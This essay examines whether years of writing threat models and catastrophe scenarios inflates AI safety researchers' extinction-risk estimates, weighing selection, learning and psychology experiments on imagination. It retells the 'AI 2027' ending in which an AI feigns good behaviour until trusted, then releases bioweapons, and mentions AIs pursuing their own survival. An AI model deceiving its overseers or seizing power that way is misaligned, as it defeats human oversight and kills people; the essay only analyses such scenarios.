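# Does long immersion in catastrophe scenarios distort the risk estimates of AI safety researchers?

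## The question and what distortion would mean

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Some researchers in the field focus on the worst outcomes, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems, and often estimate how likely they are. The nickname p(doom) refers to a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Many safety researchers give figures of 10% or more, and specialists generally give higher figures than generalist forecasters with proven records.

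Safety researchers know more about AI than almost anyone else. They have also spent years picturing in detail how it could kill people, which may make that outcome feel more likely than the evidence warrants. And people who already feared AI were probably more eager than others to take the job.

### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving the AI company Anthropic, after three years working there and at its rival OpenAI. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and builds its own successors. He also said that some of the people developing AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

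Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), backed him the same week. Hubinger wrote that he "personally" thinks the chance that AI kills all humans is ">10% within the next decade." He also admitted that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, according to Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He called the risk from existing models "low." According to GDN Online, he did not explain how the deaths would happen.

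Much of the argument that followed was about where such a number comes from. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took the post for a blunder or for fear marketing by a company about to sell shares to the public. Its own reading is that, inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Some facts count against the marketing theory. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon pointed out that he had quit two months before his equity would have vested. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander presents evidence that experts with no company ties are just as worried, and that the company leaders now giving warnings gave the same ones before they had companies.

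A sincere estimate can still be wrong, though. In *The contagion of fear* (2026), the engineer Bryan Cantrill suspected that fear passes from one expert to the next. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained that when someone with Hubinger's title says "10%", the public assumes the number comes from data or a model, when it is a personal judgment. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the journalist Amanda Shendruk called such a number "a hunch with a percent sign". Even Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

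A second estimate comes from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who was responding in November to new forecasts of very rapid AI progress. He saw a "maybe 20%" chance that alignment failures would, within a year, "prevent you from going about life normally", either because "you are dead or enslaved" or because you suffer from "collateral damage", for instance if someone has released bioweapons or major wars have started. Wennerberg (2026) quotes the passage in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

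Shlegeris and Hubinger are estimating the probability of different events, so Shlegeris's figure shouldn't be read as twice Hubinger's. Hubinger's event is the death of every human being within ten years. Shlegeris allows only one year, but he would count a war that AI set off even if most people survived it. Either man could accept the other's figure without contradicting his own. Many p(doom) figures differ in this way, and some of the apparent disagreement between speakers is about what "doom" covers.

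### What immersion consists of

Immersion here means months or years of professional work describing, modelling or rehearsing catastrophes. Much of this work goes into threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm could come about: what an AI system would need to be able to do, why it would do it, and which safeguards would have to fail. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers mentions a paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman that sorts the ways AI might kill everyone into classes and gives example scenarios for each.

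Written scenarios add dates and a plot. The best known is "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 behaves well until people trust it, fills the prairies and icecaps with factories, and in mid-2030 releases a dozen bioweapons that spread quietly through major cities. Drones then hunt down the survivors. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) with this passage, stresses that the group meant it as a forecast. At publication, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were later. Alexander, a co-author, has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three.

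The scenario drew on trend extrapolation, expert feedback and wargames, according to the introduction that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. In wargames of this kind, also called tabletop exercises, people play governments, companies and sometimes the AI systems themselves, and work through a crisis move by move. Making decisions inside a simulated catastrophe is a different experience from reading about one.

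Some of these scenarios avoid disaster. The AI Futures Project has since written a "Plan A", in which development slows and superintelligence arrives safely around 2040, and a "Plan S", in which the world stops building it. Wennerberg observes that Plan S gets only a few short paragraphs, in which life goes on much as before. Many safety researchers also spend their days running experiments on current models rather than writing scenarios, and Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of text. A job title therefore indicates only roughly how immersed someone is in catastrophe scenarios.

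### Probability, calibration and base rates

A subjective probability is a degree of belief expressed as a number. Someone who gives an event a 20% probability is about as confident in it as they would be in drawing the red ball without looking from a bag of one red and four white balls. The number reflects what the person knows, so two people with different information can reasonably give different numbers.

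A single estimate of this kind can hardly ever be shown to be wrong. Suppose that November 2027 comes and life is normal. Shlegeris, at 20%, gave that outcome an 80% chance, and a sceptic at 1% gave it 99%, so the result favours the sceptic only slightly. An observer can check a long series of forecasts for calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About a fifth of the events a forecaster gives 20% should happen, and about seven in ten of those given 70%.

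Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the example of a car insurer, which looks up the accident records of similar drivers. Asteroid risk is harder to estimate because nobody has recorded an impact big enough to threaten humanity. But astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, their frequency falls with size in a regular way, and physics helps estimate the damage a large one would do.

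Both methods are of limited use for AI catastrophe. AI has so far caused too few deaths to show a trend. Even if there were a trend, titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, it would describe current systems, and the worry is about future ones.

### Distortion, learning and selection

Distortion means a shift in a researcher's probability estimate, up or down, that their evidence does not justify. An estimate is distorted if it rises because the scenarios have become vivid, or if it falls because the subject has become routine or because a higher figure would mean resigning from a good job.

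Learning also changes risk estimates, and from outside it can look identical to distortion, but someone who becomes more worried by learning has a reason for changing their mind. Gowers, for example, had until recently given extinction risk from AI little thought, and specialists had long since answered the kind of objections he raised. He used to argue that an AI would need to have wants in order to want to kill anyone. In 2026 he joined the advisory panel of a new safety institute, started reading, and found existing replies to his objections that he would need to answer.

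Gowers also admits that part of him long resisted the subject because he feared the moral obligations that would follow if he came to believe in, say, a 30% chance of extinction within five years. That fear is a motive for keeping an estimate low, and it affects people who have never written a catastrophe scenario, so outsiders are a poor neutral standard for judging the specialists' estimates.

Selection is a difference between groups that arises from who joins, who stays and who answers the survey, even if nobody changes their mind. If people who already think AI is dangerous become safety researchers and unworried people choose other work, the two groups will differ from the first day. All three processes can happen at once, and any of them would produce a high average p(doom) among safety researchers.

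### Whether the numbers are estimates at all

Some critics would reject the question because they think there are no sound estimates to distort. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, say that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by pointing to past cases, deriving the risk from a trusted theory, or showing a record of good judgment. They argue that the proposed past cases (animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths) don't help predict whether anybody will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, and that no theory of AI development is nearly as reliable as the physics used to predict asteroid impacts. They call the estimates that remain "feelings dressed up as numbers".

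Their most original argument is about track records. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and those probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One reports the truth. The other never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times. Their forecasts differ only on the one question in a hundred where the true probability is below 1%, and luck on the other questions swamps the effect on their scores. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and the Brier rule uses the squared error. If the floor is ε, the average gap between the two forecasters' scores is of the order of ε² under the logarithmic rule and ε³ under the Brier rule. The number of forecasts needed to tell them apart grows as the inverse square of that gap. With ε at 0.01, that is roughly a hundred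 million forecasts for the logarithmic rule and a trillion for Brier.

The calculation is sound for its set-up, but the result depends heavily on mixing rare events with everything else. A test on rare events alone needs far fewer questions. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because if 1% were correct, there would be only about a one in twenty chance of that result. Researchers can therefore detect a habit of inflating small risks if they ask enough questions about small risks and those questions resolve.

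The economist Tim Harford raises a similar point as a sceptic, asking in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) what a sensible estimate would look like. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasting was to set an objective measure and a deadline, then wait for the result, which is little use when the forecast is human extinction. But Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast AI-caused losses of increasing severity, from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. The smaller losses are observable and may tell us something about the larger ones. The forecasts for the most severe loss were below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

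Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only reasons why estimates might be too high. They acknowledge in a footnote that estimates might also be too low for other reasons, but set those reasons aside because high estimates are being used to justify restrictions on AI, which puts the burden of proof on those who hold them. That may be a fair rule for policy, but it doesn't help determine who is mistaken, since someone who says one in a million has no better reference class than someone who says one in ten.

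Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who takes extinction risk from AI very seriously, answered them two years later with more sympathy than one might expect. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court, which throws out some good evidence because its rules have to work for people with biases and conflicts of interest. She thinks science's rules are worth having, and expects that relaxing them would lead to vaccine bans sooner than to careful AI regulation. But she objects that they are slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus, and there may be less time than that to respond to AI.

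Arrhenius's example shows that a speculative argument can be right. It is weaker evidence of how often such arguments are right, because people remember him for being right. Cotra's distinction between speculative and baseless is still the one that matters here. Both evidence and things that are not evidence can influence a guess.

An estimate can be called distorted even when nobody knows the true value. One sign is incoherence. A person who gives 10% to extinction by 2036 cannot coherently give 8% to extinction by 2050, because extinction by 2036 is also extinction by 2050. Another sign is sensitivity to irrelevant features of the question, such as whether the forecaster answers with a percentage or odds. A third is poor forecasting on related questions that do resolve, such as when AI will pass a certain test or how much damage it will have done by next year.

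None of these is conclusive. A set of estimates can be coherent and still all be wrong, and skill at forecasting related questions may not carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that nobody would believe a brilliant election forecaster who announced an alien landing. Everyone is also a little incoherent, so these faults would suggest that immersion is the cause only if they were worse in immersed people than in similar people who weren't immersed.

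### The ideal study

A clean test would randomly assign a few thousand capable people who have never worked on AI risk to two groups. Both groups would follow the same technical evidence about AI for five years, but only one would also write threat models and scenarios and play tabletop exercises. Random assignment would make the groups similar at the start, so selection would not explain a later difference in their risk estimates. Giving them the same evidence would remove much of the difference due to learning. Each year, the experimenters would ask everyone the same carefully worded questions, including many whose answers would later become known, and they would keep tracking people who quit.

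Even this might not settle the matter. The scenario writers could end up more worried because writing out a route to disaster reveals steps that nobody had noticed, which is a kind of learning. Telling this apart from distortion would require checking their forecasts on questions whose answers become known. If those forecasts got worse as the writers' fear grew, distortion would be the better explanation.

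Nobody has run such a study, and recruiting participants would probably be hard. Cotra describes a much milder experiment by the evaluation group METR, which randomly allowed or forbade programmers to use AI tools on their tasks. It broke down when participants began dropping out or changing what they worked on because they feared having to do their normal tasks without AI. If some programmers would not accept random assignment for individual tasks, researchers are unlikely to accept it for five years of their careers. The existing evidence can only partly substitute for such a study. Laboratory experiments use random assignment but last minutes instead of years. Tournaments, surveys, forecasting records and the histories of other professions provide evidence about real specialists, but without random assignment.

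## What a gap between two groups can show

Without random assignment, most of the evidence about real researchers is that safety specialists estimate a higher risk than some other group does. In tournaments, for example, generalist forecasters have given lower estimates than specialists. Such a gap can arise in at least four ways, and more than one may apply.

Specialists may give higher risk estimates because they know more about the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that capable AIs with very different aims would still pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival. The experts who worried least were also the least familiar with ideas of this kind. Perhaps knowing more makes people worry, or perhaps people who already worry read more about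 the risks and then take jobs in AI safety, in which case the gap is due to selection. The gap could also be due to distortion, if researchers started with ordinary views and years of writing threat models raised their estimates further than the evidence justified.

The specialists' estimates may also be about right and the outsiders' too low. An outsider may have thought about the question for only a minute, or may reject the conclusion because it sounds like science fiction. Gowers admitted that he did not want to believe it. This explanation differs from one in which specialists have learned something outsiders haven't, because outsiders can have the same evidence and still misjudge it.

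### A field in which nobody changed their mind

Selection can produce a surprisingly large gap by itself. The easiest way to see this is to work in log-odds, a scale that suits small probabilities better than percentages do. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or one to four. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

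log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 5% has about −2.9, and 1.8% has about −4. Adding one percentage point doubles a risk of 1% but hardly changes a risk of 50%. In log-odds, the first increase is 0.70 and the second is 0.04. Evidence also adds up on this scale. If someone learns a fact that is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, their log-odds should rise by ln 2, or about 0.7, whatever their starting estimate.

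Suppose, with invented numbers, that a population's estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) in log-odds, with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The median estimate is 1.8%, and about two-thirds of people fall between 0.4% and 7.6%. Suppose also that only people with estimates above 5% are willing to make a career of AI safety. That threshold is 0.70 standard deviations above the mean, and about 24% of the population is above it. The median person in this group is 1.17 standard deviations above the mean, with log-odds of −2.24, or a probability of about 9.6%.

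If everyone who clears the bar joins the field, the median estimate among everyone else is about 1.1%. The specialists' median would be more than eight times as high, although nobody has changed their mind, learned anything or written a scenario. With a bar of 10%, about 11% of people would qualify, and their median would be about 16%. People don't choose careers by a sharp cut-off, but any rule that makes worried people more likely to join pushes the figures in the same direction.

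A poll of a Harvard audience gives some idea of how large a gap self-selection can produce. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled people who had chosen to hear Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both polls was in the 40–60% band. When Grace and colleagues put a similar question to AI researchers in 2023, the median was 5%. The comparison is rough, because Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced a good deal between the two surveys. Still, only ten of the 89 called themselves experts, so long professional immersion can't explain much of the difference.

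In the same audience, people who had heard a great deal about the arguments did not start out with higher estimates than people who had heard little. This is weak evidence against the idea that immersion raises estimates, because newcomers who attend such a talk are probably more worried than most newcomers, which could hide a difference that exists in the wider population. After about an hour of talk and discussion, nine of the 15 people with little prior familiarity had raised their estimates and none had lowered them. Of the ten experts, none had raised their estimates and two had lowered them. The newcomers may have learned something, or the speaker may simply have frightened them, and the poll results are consistent with either.

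### How much to discount an entrant's estimate

Suppose an entrant to the imaginary field says 9.6%. How seriously should an outsider take this? It depends on why people's estimates differed to begin with. Some of the variation may reflect evidence: one person has read more, or has seen a model do something alarming. The rest is noise, which here includes temperament, mood and the opinions of friends. If evidence and noise are independent and both follow bell curves, the best adjusted estimate is

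L′ = m + r(L − m)

where L is the person's log-odds, m is the population mean and r is the share of the variance (the squared standard deviation) that reflects evidence. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls an unusual estimate back towards the average. With r at one half, the median entrant's log-odds go from −2.24 to −3.12, and 9.6% becomes 4.2%.

| Share of the variation that reflects evidence | Adjusted estimate for an entrant who says 9.6% |
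|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| A quarter | 2.8% |
| Half | 4.2% |
| Three-quarters | 6.4% |
| All | 9.6% |

If all the variation in p(doom) estimates reflects evidence, there is no reason to discount the estimates of people who enter AI safety, since they differ from everyone else only in what they know. Nobody has measured how much of the variation does reflect evidence. Asking the same people twice, a month apart, would reveal some of the noise, but it would miss the noise that comes from stable temperament, because a lifelong pessimist would give the same high estimate both times.

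Similar corrections are familiar from other fields. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) deals with the general case, in which a statistician has many noisy estimates and the largest few probably overshoot the truth. The size of the correction depends on how extreme and how noisy an estimate is, not on the entry rule. An accountant's estimate of 9.6% therefore needs the same discount as a safety researcher's, unless the researcher's is based more on evidence, as it may well be.

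Selection biases the average of a group's risk estimates. In a random group, some people overestimate the risk and others underestimate it, so most of the errors cancel out. Among people who chose to enter AI safety, the errors tend towards overestimation, and polling a thousand of them instead of ten doesn't correct this. Agreement among a large majority of safety researchers that the risk is high is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement would be in a group that people had joined for unrelated reasons.

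The formula also favours the outsiders, because it pulls every estimate towards the population mean, which makes sense only if the population is about right on average. If most people underestimate the risk because they have never considered it, shrinking the specialists' figures towards theirs makes the answer worse. Even if the formula is right, low estimates should also rise. With r at one half, the outsiders' median should go from 1.1% to about 1.4%.

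The closest precedent for this reasoning is AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, which concerns forecasts of when AI will match human abilities. People who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and even more likely to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like ability. In a set of past predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median researcher elsewhere in AI, who expected it sooner than other people did. AI Impacts concedes that expertise is hard to rule out as the cause, but argues that the selection bias is probably no larger than the gap and that most of it is in the forecasts of the smaller, selected group.

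The second half of that argument holds in the imaginary population, where the entrants' median is 1.76 above the mean in log-odds and the outsiders' is only 0.46 below it. The cap is less reliable for p(doom), because it assumes that nothing else lowers the specialists' estimates. If worried people join and then grow used to the danger, the selection effect could be large even when the gap is small or zero.

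### Selection in the other direction

Selection also affects the comparison groups, though critics of high estimates usually apply it only to safety researchers. A forecaster who comes to believe that AI may kill everyone has a good reason to leave forecasting for safety work, and the forecasters who remain will be less worried on average than the original group. In the imaginary population, if everyone with an estimate above 5% leaves, the median falls from 1.8% to 1.1%. If only a few of them leave, the median hardly changes.

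Something similar may happen among the people who build AI, because some of those who see a lot of danger will refuse the work. Kestin and Soares mention career selection as one reason why AI researchers' estimates might be too low. The selection is imperfect, since some people join AI companies because they fear what will happen if only the unafraid do. But the AI researchers who answer a survey still aren't neutral people who happen to know about AI.

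People who think the idea of an AI catastrophe is silly rarely work out a probability for it, let alone publish one. Collections of published p(doom) figures will therefore lean high, even if every person in them is perfectly calibrated.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Concluding that the specialists are wrong because their views have a suspicious origin would be what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Someone who went into AI safety after being frightened by a novel may still be right about AI. And if safety researchers can be accused of believing in the danger because their jobs depend on it, AI developers can be accused of disbelieving in it for the same reason, but neither accusation shows how dangerous AI is.

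But the origin of a belief is sometimes a reason to trust it less. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) starts with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a distinction about language that Harvard students tended to reject, although both groups had heard the same arguments. Cohen accepted it, and was disturbed to think that his choice of university might be the reason.

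To work out when such a discovery should matter, Vavova imagines an experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people, and become convinced that they do. The experimenters then write to say that half the participants saw hidden images that made them read the data that way, but they can't tell you which half you were in. You can't settle the matter by reasoning that pets do help, that you believe they do, and that you were therefore lucky enough to be in the other half, because that argument relies on the belief in doubt. The experimenters could in theory have seen hidden images too, but they have no particular reason to think so and needn't change their beliefs.

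Under Vavova's rule, you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good reason to think you are mistaken about it. That reason must be independent of the belief and the arguments for it. The mere possibility of error isn't enough, because if it were, nobody could believe anything.

Evidence that rehearsing catastrophes commonly distorts judgment would give a safety researcher a reason to lower their p(doom), but the mere possibility does not. Given such evidence, the researcher couldn't tell whether their own judgment was distorted by rereading their threat models and finding them convincing. They could look at how their forecasts on other questions had turned out, or at what they believed before they took the job. They would also need to know whether the influence raises or lowers their estimates because, as Vavova points out, one generally can't correct for an influence without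 knowing what it did.

The gap may instead come from selection, if AI safety hiring favors people who were already worried. Learning this would give an individual researcher no new reason for self-doubt, but other people would have reason to give less weight to how many researchers agree.

### What each explanation predicts

To explain a gap between two groups, we can start by finding out what people believed before they joined. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) compares three earlier surveys, in which 60–73% of philosophers of religion believed in God, against 12–24% of other philosophers. De Cruz's own survey suggests that this gap comes more from who enters the field than from the field's arguments persuading people. Of the 139 philosophers of religion asked about their histories, 17 had gone from belief to unbelief or agnosticism and 13 had gone the other way.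 About 44% gave their religious identity, experience or upbringing as a reason for choosing the field.

Of the 85 theists in the sample, 11 had once been atheists or agnostics. If none of those 11 had converted, theists would still make up more than half the sample, so most of the gap must have been there from the start. But the respondents were volunteers recalling their own pasts, and the sample would have missed anyone who had lost both their faith and their interest in the subject.

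Following the same people over time avoids relying on their memory. Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, did this to find out why economics students give less to charity than other students. They used University of Washington records to track individual students' donations and economics courses, and found a selection effect among economics majors.

For AI safety researchers, the four explanations predict different things:

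| Explanation | Estimates on joining | Estimates afterwards | If outsiders study the same arguments | Forecasts on questions that get settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Close to those of similar outsiders | Move when particular findings or arguments appear | Outsiders move towards the specialists | Specialists do better |
| Selection | Already high | Change little | Much of the gap remains | If noise drove entry, specialists overpredict harm from the first day |
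| Distortion | Close to those of similar outsiders | Rise with time spent on scenarios, even without new evidence | Much of the gap remains | Specialists overpredict harm, and more so as the years pass |
| Outsider error | High or low | Change little | Outsiders stay low, even when they can state the arguments | Outsiders underpredict AI's progress or its harms |

The distortion row covers the case where immersion raises estimates. If familiarity dulls the sense of danger instead, estimates should fall with years in the field, and long-serving researchers should underpredict harm.

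Comparing researchers by years of service can be misleading, because those who stop worrying may leave the field. The average risk estimate could be higher among ten-year veterans than among newcomers even if no individual's estimate had risen. A single comparison of junior and senior researchers can't rule this out.

An experiment could also test for distortion without relying on anyone's career. If picturing a disaster makes it seem more likely, people randomly assigned to imagine one should raise their estimates, unlike people given the same facts but not asked to imagine it.

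## Experiments on imagining and fearing an event

Psychologists have run short versions of that experiment since the 1970s, mostly with students and seldom for more than an hour or two. Many were testing an idea about how people judge probabilities when they have no statistics.

### Availability

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. They called this shortcut the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it leads to wrong judgments when an example is memorable for other reasons.

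In their best-known test, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the participants chose first place for most of the letters, and the median guess was that the letters appear first twice as often as third. Tversky and Kahneman think this is because words that start with K, like "kitchen", come to mind more easily than words with K in third place, like "bake".

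Their choice of letters weakens the result. According to the word count they used, only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, and all five test letters were among them. Someone who assumed, without trying to recall any words, that consonants are more common in first place would be right about most consonants but wrong about all five in the test.

In 1973, Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event has no useful history, people make up stories leading from the present to the event, and think it likely if a convincing story comes easily. A film about an accidental nuclear war should therefore make such a war seem more likely for a while. They added that "continued preoccupation with an outcome may increase its availability", and so its perceived likelihood. This is almost exactly the worry about AI safety researchers, but Tversky and Kahneman offered only arguments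 for these conjectures and no data.

The same paper describes an error in the other direction. The geographer Robert Kates had found that people managing land on flood plains rarely worried about floods larger than those they had recently seen. People who judge risk by what is easy to imagine will tend to underrate a kind of disaster that has never happened, so outsiders' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI could be too low.

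### Imagining elections, arrests and diseases

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning it. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game. But the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ, so the effect was not very robust even within one experiment.

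Carroll's election study is a good model for the question about AI because imagining a Carter victory gives people no new information about the voters. If their estimate of his chances changes after they imagine it, learning is unlikely to be the reason.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying a cable television service were more likely to subscribe to one later. Gaesser (2013), in *Constructing Memory, Imagination, and Empathy*, adds that the homeowners' raised estimates predicted who had subscribed two to three months afterwards.

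That last result isn't evidence of distortion, because homeowners decide for themselves whether to buy cable television. If imagining it made them want it, they were right to think they had become more likely to buy it. The same applies to the psychologist Craig Anderson's 1983 finding that people who more often imagined doing something, such as donating blood, became more confident that they would do it. A safety researcher who imagines an AI seizing power has much less influence over whether it happens, so Carroll's election experiment is the closer comparison.

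Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely, if the event is hard to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues showed this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985). Students read about a disease that was supposedly spreading on a university campus. Some read that it caused symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the easily pictured symptoms judged themselves more likely to catch the disease. Those who tried to imagine the other symptoms judged themselves less likely to catch it than students who only read the same description.

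Threat models also vary in how easy they are to picture. Most people can picture a released virus. A slow transfer of economic and political power to machines is harder to picture, and so is an attack by a superintelligence using technology that no human has thought of. If Sherman's result applies to AI safety researchers, those who work on the virus should become more worried by imagining it, while those who struggle to picture the other two scenarios might become less worried. Neither change would be evidence of which scenario is the most dangerous.

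### Treating a hypothesis as true

Availability is one explanation for these results. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed the experiments and proposed another. To imagine or explain an outcome, a person has to assume temporarily that it is true. While they do, they look for evidence that fits it, interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour, and neglect other outcomes that would fit just as well. This bias persists when they later estimate how likely the outcome is. On Koehler's account, any task that requires someone to treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it, even if what they imagine isn't vivid or frightening.

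In a 1977 experiment, Ross, Lepper and colleagues gave people detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have done a particular thing, such as killing themselves or giving money to the Peace Corps. Participants who had explained an event thought the patient more likely to do it, even though they knew it was hypothetical. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes this work and many later studies on elections, sport and theories about society. In one of them, the extra confidence lasted at least a week.

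Writing a threat model is close to what these participants did. The author starts from an outcome, such as an AI escaping human control, and works out how it could happen. Koehler's account predicts that this will raise the author's confidence in the outcome more than the reasoning justifies.

The same prediction applies to people who argue that AI systems are safe. AI companies write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Someone writing a safety case also starts from a conclusion and looks for reasons to support it, so months of this work should make a system seem safer than it is. If the prediction holds for both groups, the direction of the distortion will depend on what researchers have been asked to explain, and a job at a safety institute or an AI company could distort their estimates in either direction.

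Koehler's account also suggests a remedy that several experimenters had tried. When they asked people who had explained one outcome to explain the opposite one as well, the bias shrank. To find out why, Hirt and Markman ran three experiments in which participants explained either one hypothetical outcome or two. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias even when it wasn't the opposite of the first, because it prompted people to think of further possibilities that nobody had mentioned. Explaining a far-fetched alternative helped much less than explaining a plausible one.

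These findings give researchers some reason to care about the balance of scenarios they write. A group that works through several detailed futures in which AI goes well should be less prone to the bias than one that only works through disasters. Writing a few paragraphs about a good outcome would probably not help much if the researchers find that outcome hard to believe.

In a more recent paper on explanation, Tešić and Hahn still describe it as a consistent finding that explaining something raises confidence in it. The basic effect has appeared in many laboratories and with many kinds of event. But much of the evidence dates from before psychologists routinely registered their predictions in advance, and there seems to be no large, preregistered repeat of Carroll's election study or Sherman's disease study. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but its size is much less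 certain.

### When examples are hard to find

If people judge by how easily examples come to mind, asking them for more examples could weaken the judgment those examples support. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of retrieval as information*, asked 40 students to describe either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved either assertively or unassertively. The task was easy with six occasions but hard with twelve. The students then rated their own assertiveness on scales from 1 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more assertive.

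| Examples described | Assertive behaviour | Unassertive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Twelve | 5.2 | 6.2 |

Students who came up with twelve examples of their own assertiveness thought themselves less assertive than those who came up with six. They seem to have reasoned that if examples were so hard to find, they couldn't be very assertive. The pattern fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, since chance alone would produce one at least as strong about 7% of the time. A second experiment with 158 students found the same pattern with smaller differences, but this time it was statistically significant.

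Applied to AI, this predicts that a beginner asked for a dozen ways AI could kill everyone will struggle after the fourth or fifth, and may conclude that the danger is remote. A professional already knows a dozen after years of practice, and so wouldn't have the difficulty that keeps other people's estimates down. But a professional who has to invent scenarios that nobody has published might struggle as the beginner did, and become less worried.

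The evidence for the effect behind these predictions is mixed. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined 582 results from 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect on average. The feeling of ease accounted for a third to a half of it. They also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, which had inflated the effect by up to a third.

Large single studies have given the effect less support. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a project that repeated twelve experiments with a large, nationally representative sample. Eleven worked, but the assertiveness study failed. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (2021) reports another failure, with 661 participants, and three further studies in which ease made no difference to how eyewitnesses judged their own testimony.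 In three of the four studies, participants did find the harder task harder but drew no conclusion from it. Large samples deserve more trust than a collection of small ones that journals have partly filtered, so the assertiveness finding is a poor basis for predictions about anyone. Ease may still sometimes affect judgment, since the combined studies used many other designs.

### Imagining the same thing again and again

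Most of these experiments had people imagine something once. *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) studied repetition. Thirty students listed people, places and objects they knew, and the experimenters combined these at random. For each of 90 combinations, the students had 12.5 seconds to imagine an encounter that might happen to them within five years and would leave them feeling good, bad or neutral. The next day they imagined half of the encounters three more times, then went through all 90 once more and rated each for plausibility from 1 to 5.

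| Kind of encounter | Imagined once that day | Imagined four times that day |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

Repetition made the positive and negative encounters seem more plausible, but the small rise for neutral ones could easily be chance. The standardised effects were large, at 0.89 for negative encounters and 0.72 for positive ones. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report the largest rises in emotional arousal (a correlation of 0.59). The correlations with ease (0.42) and detail (0.38) were weaker, but with only 30 people, the differences between these three correlations mean little.

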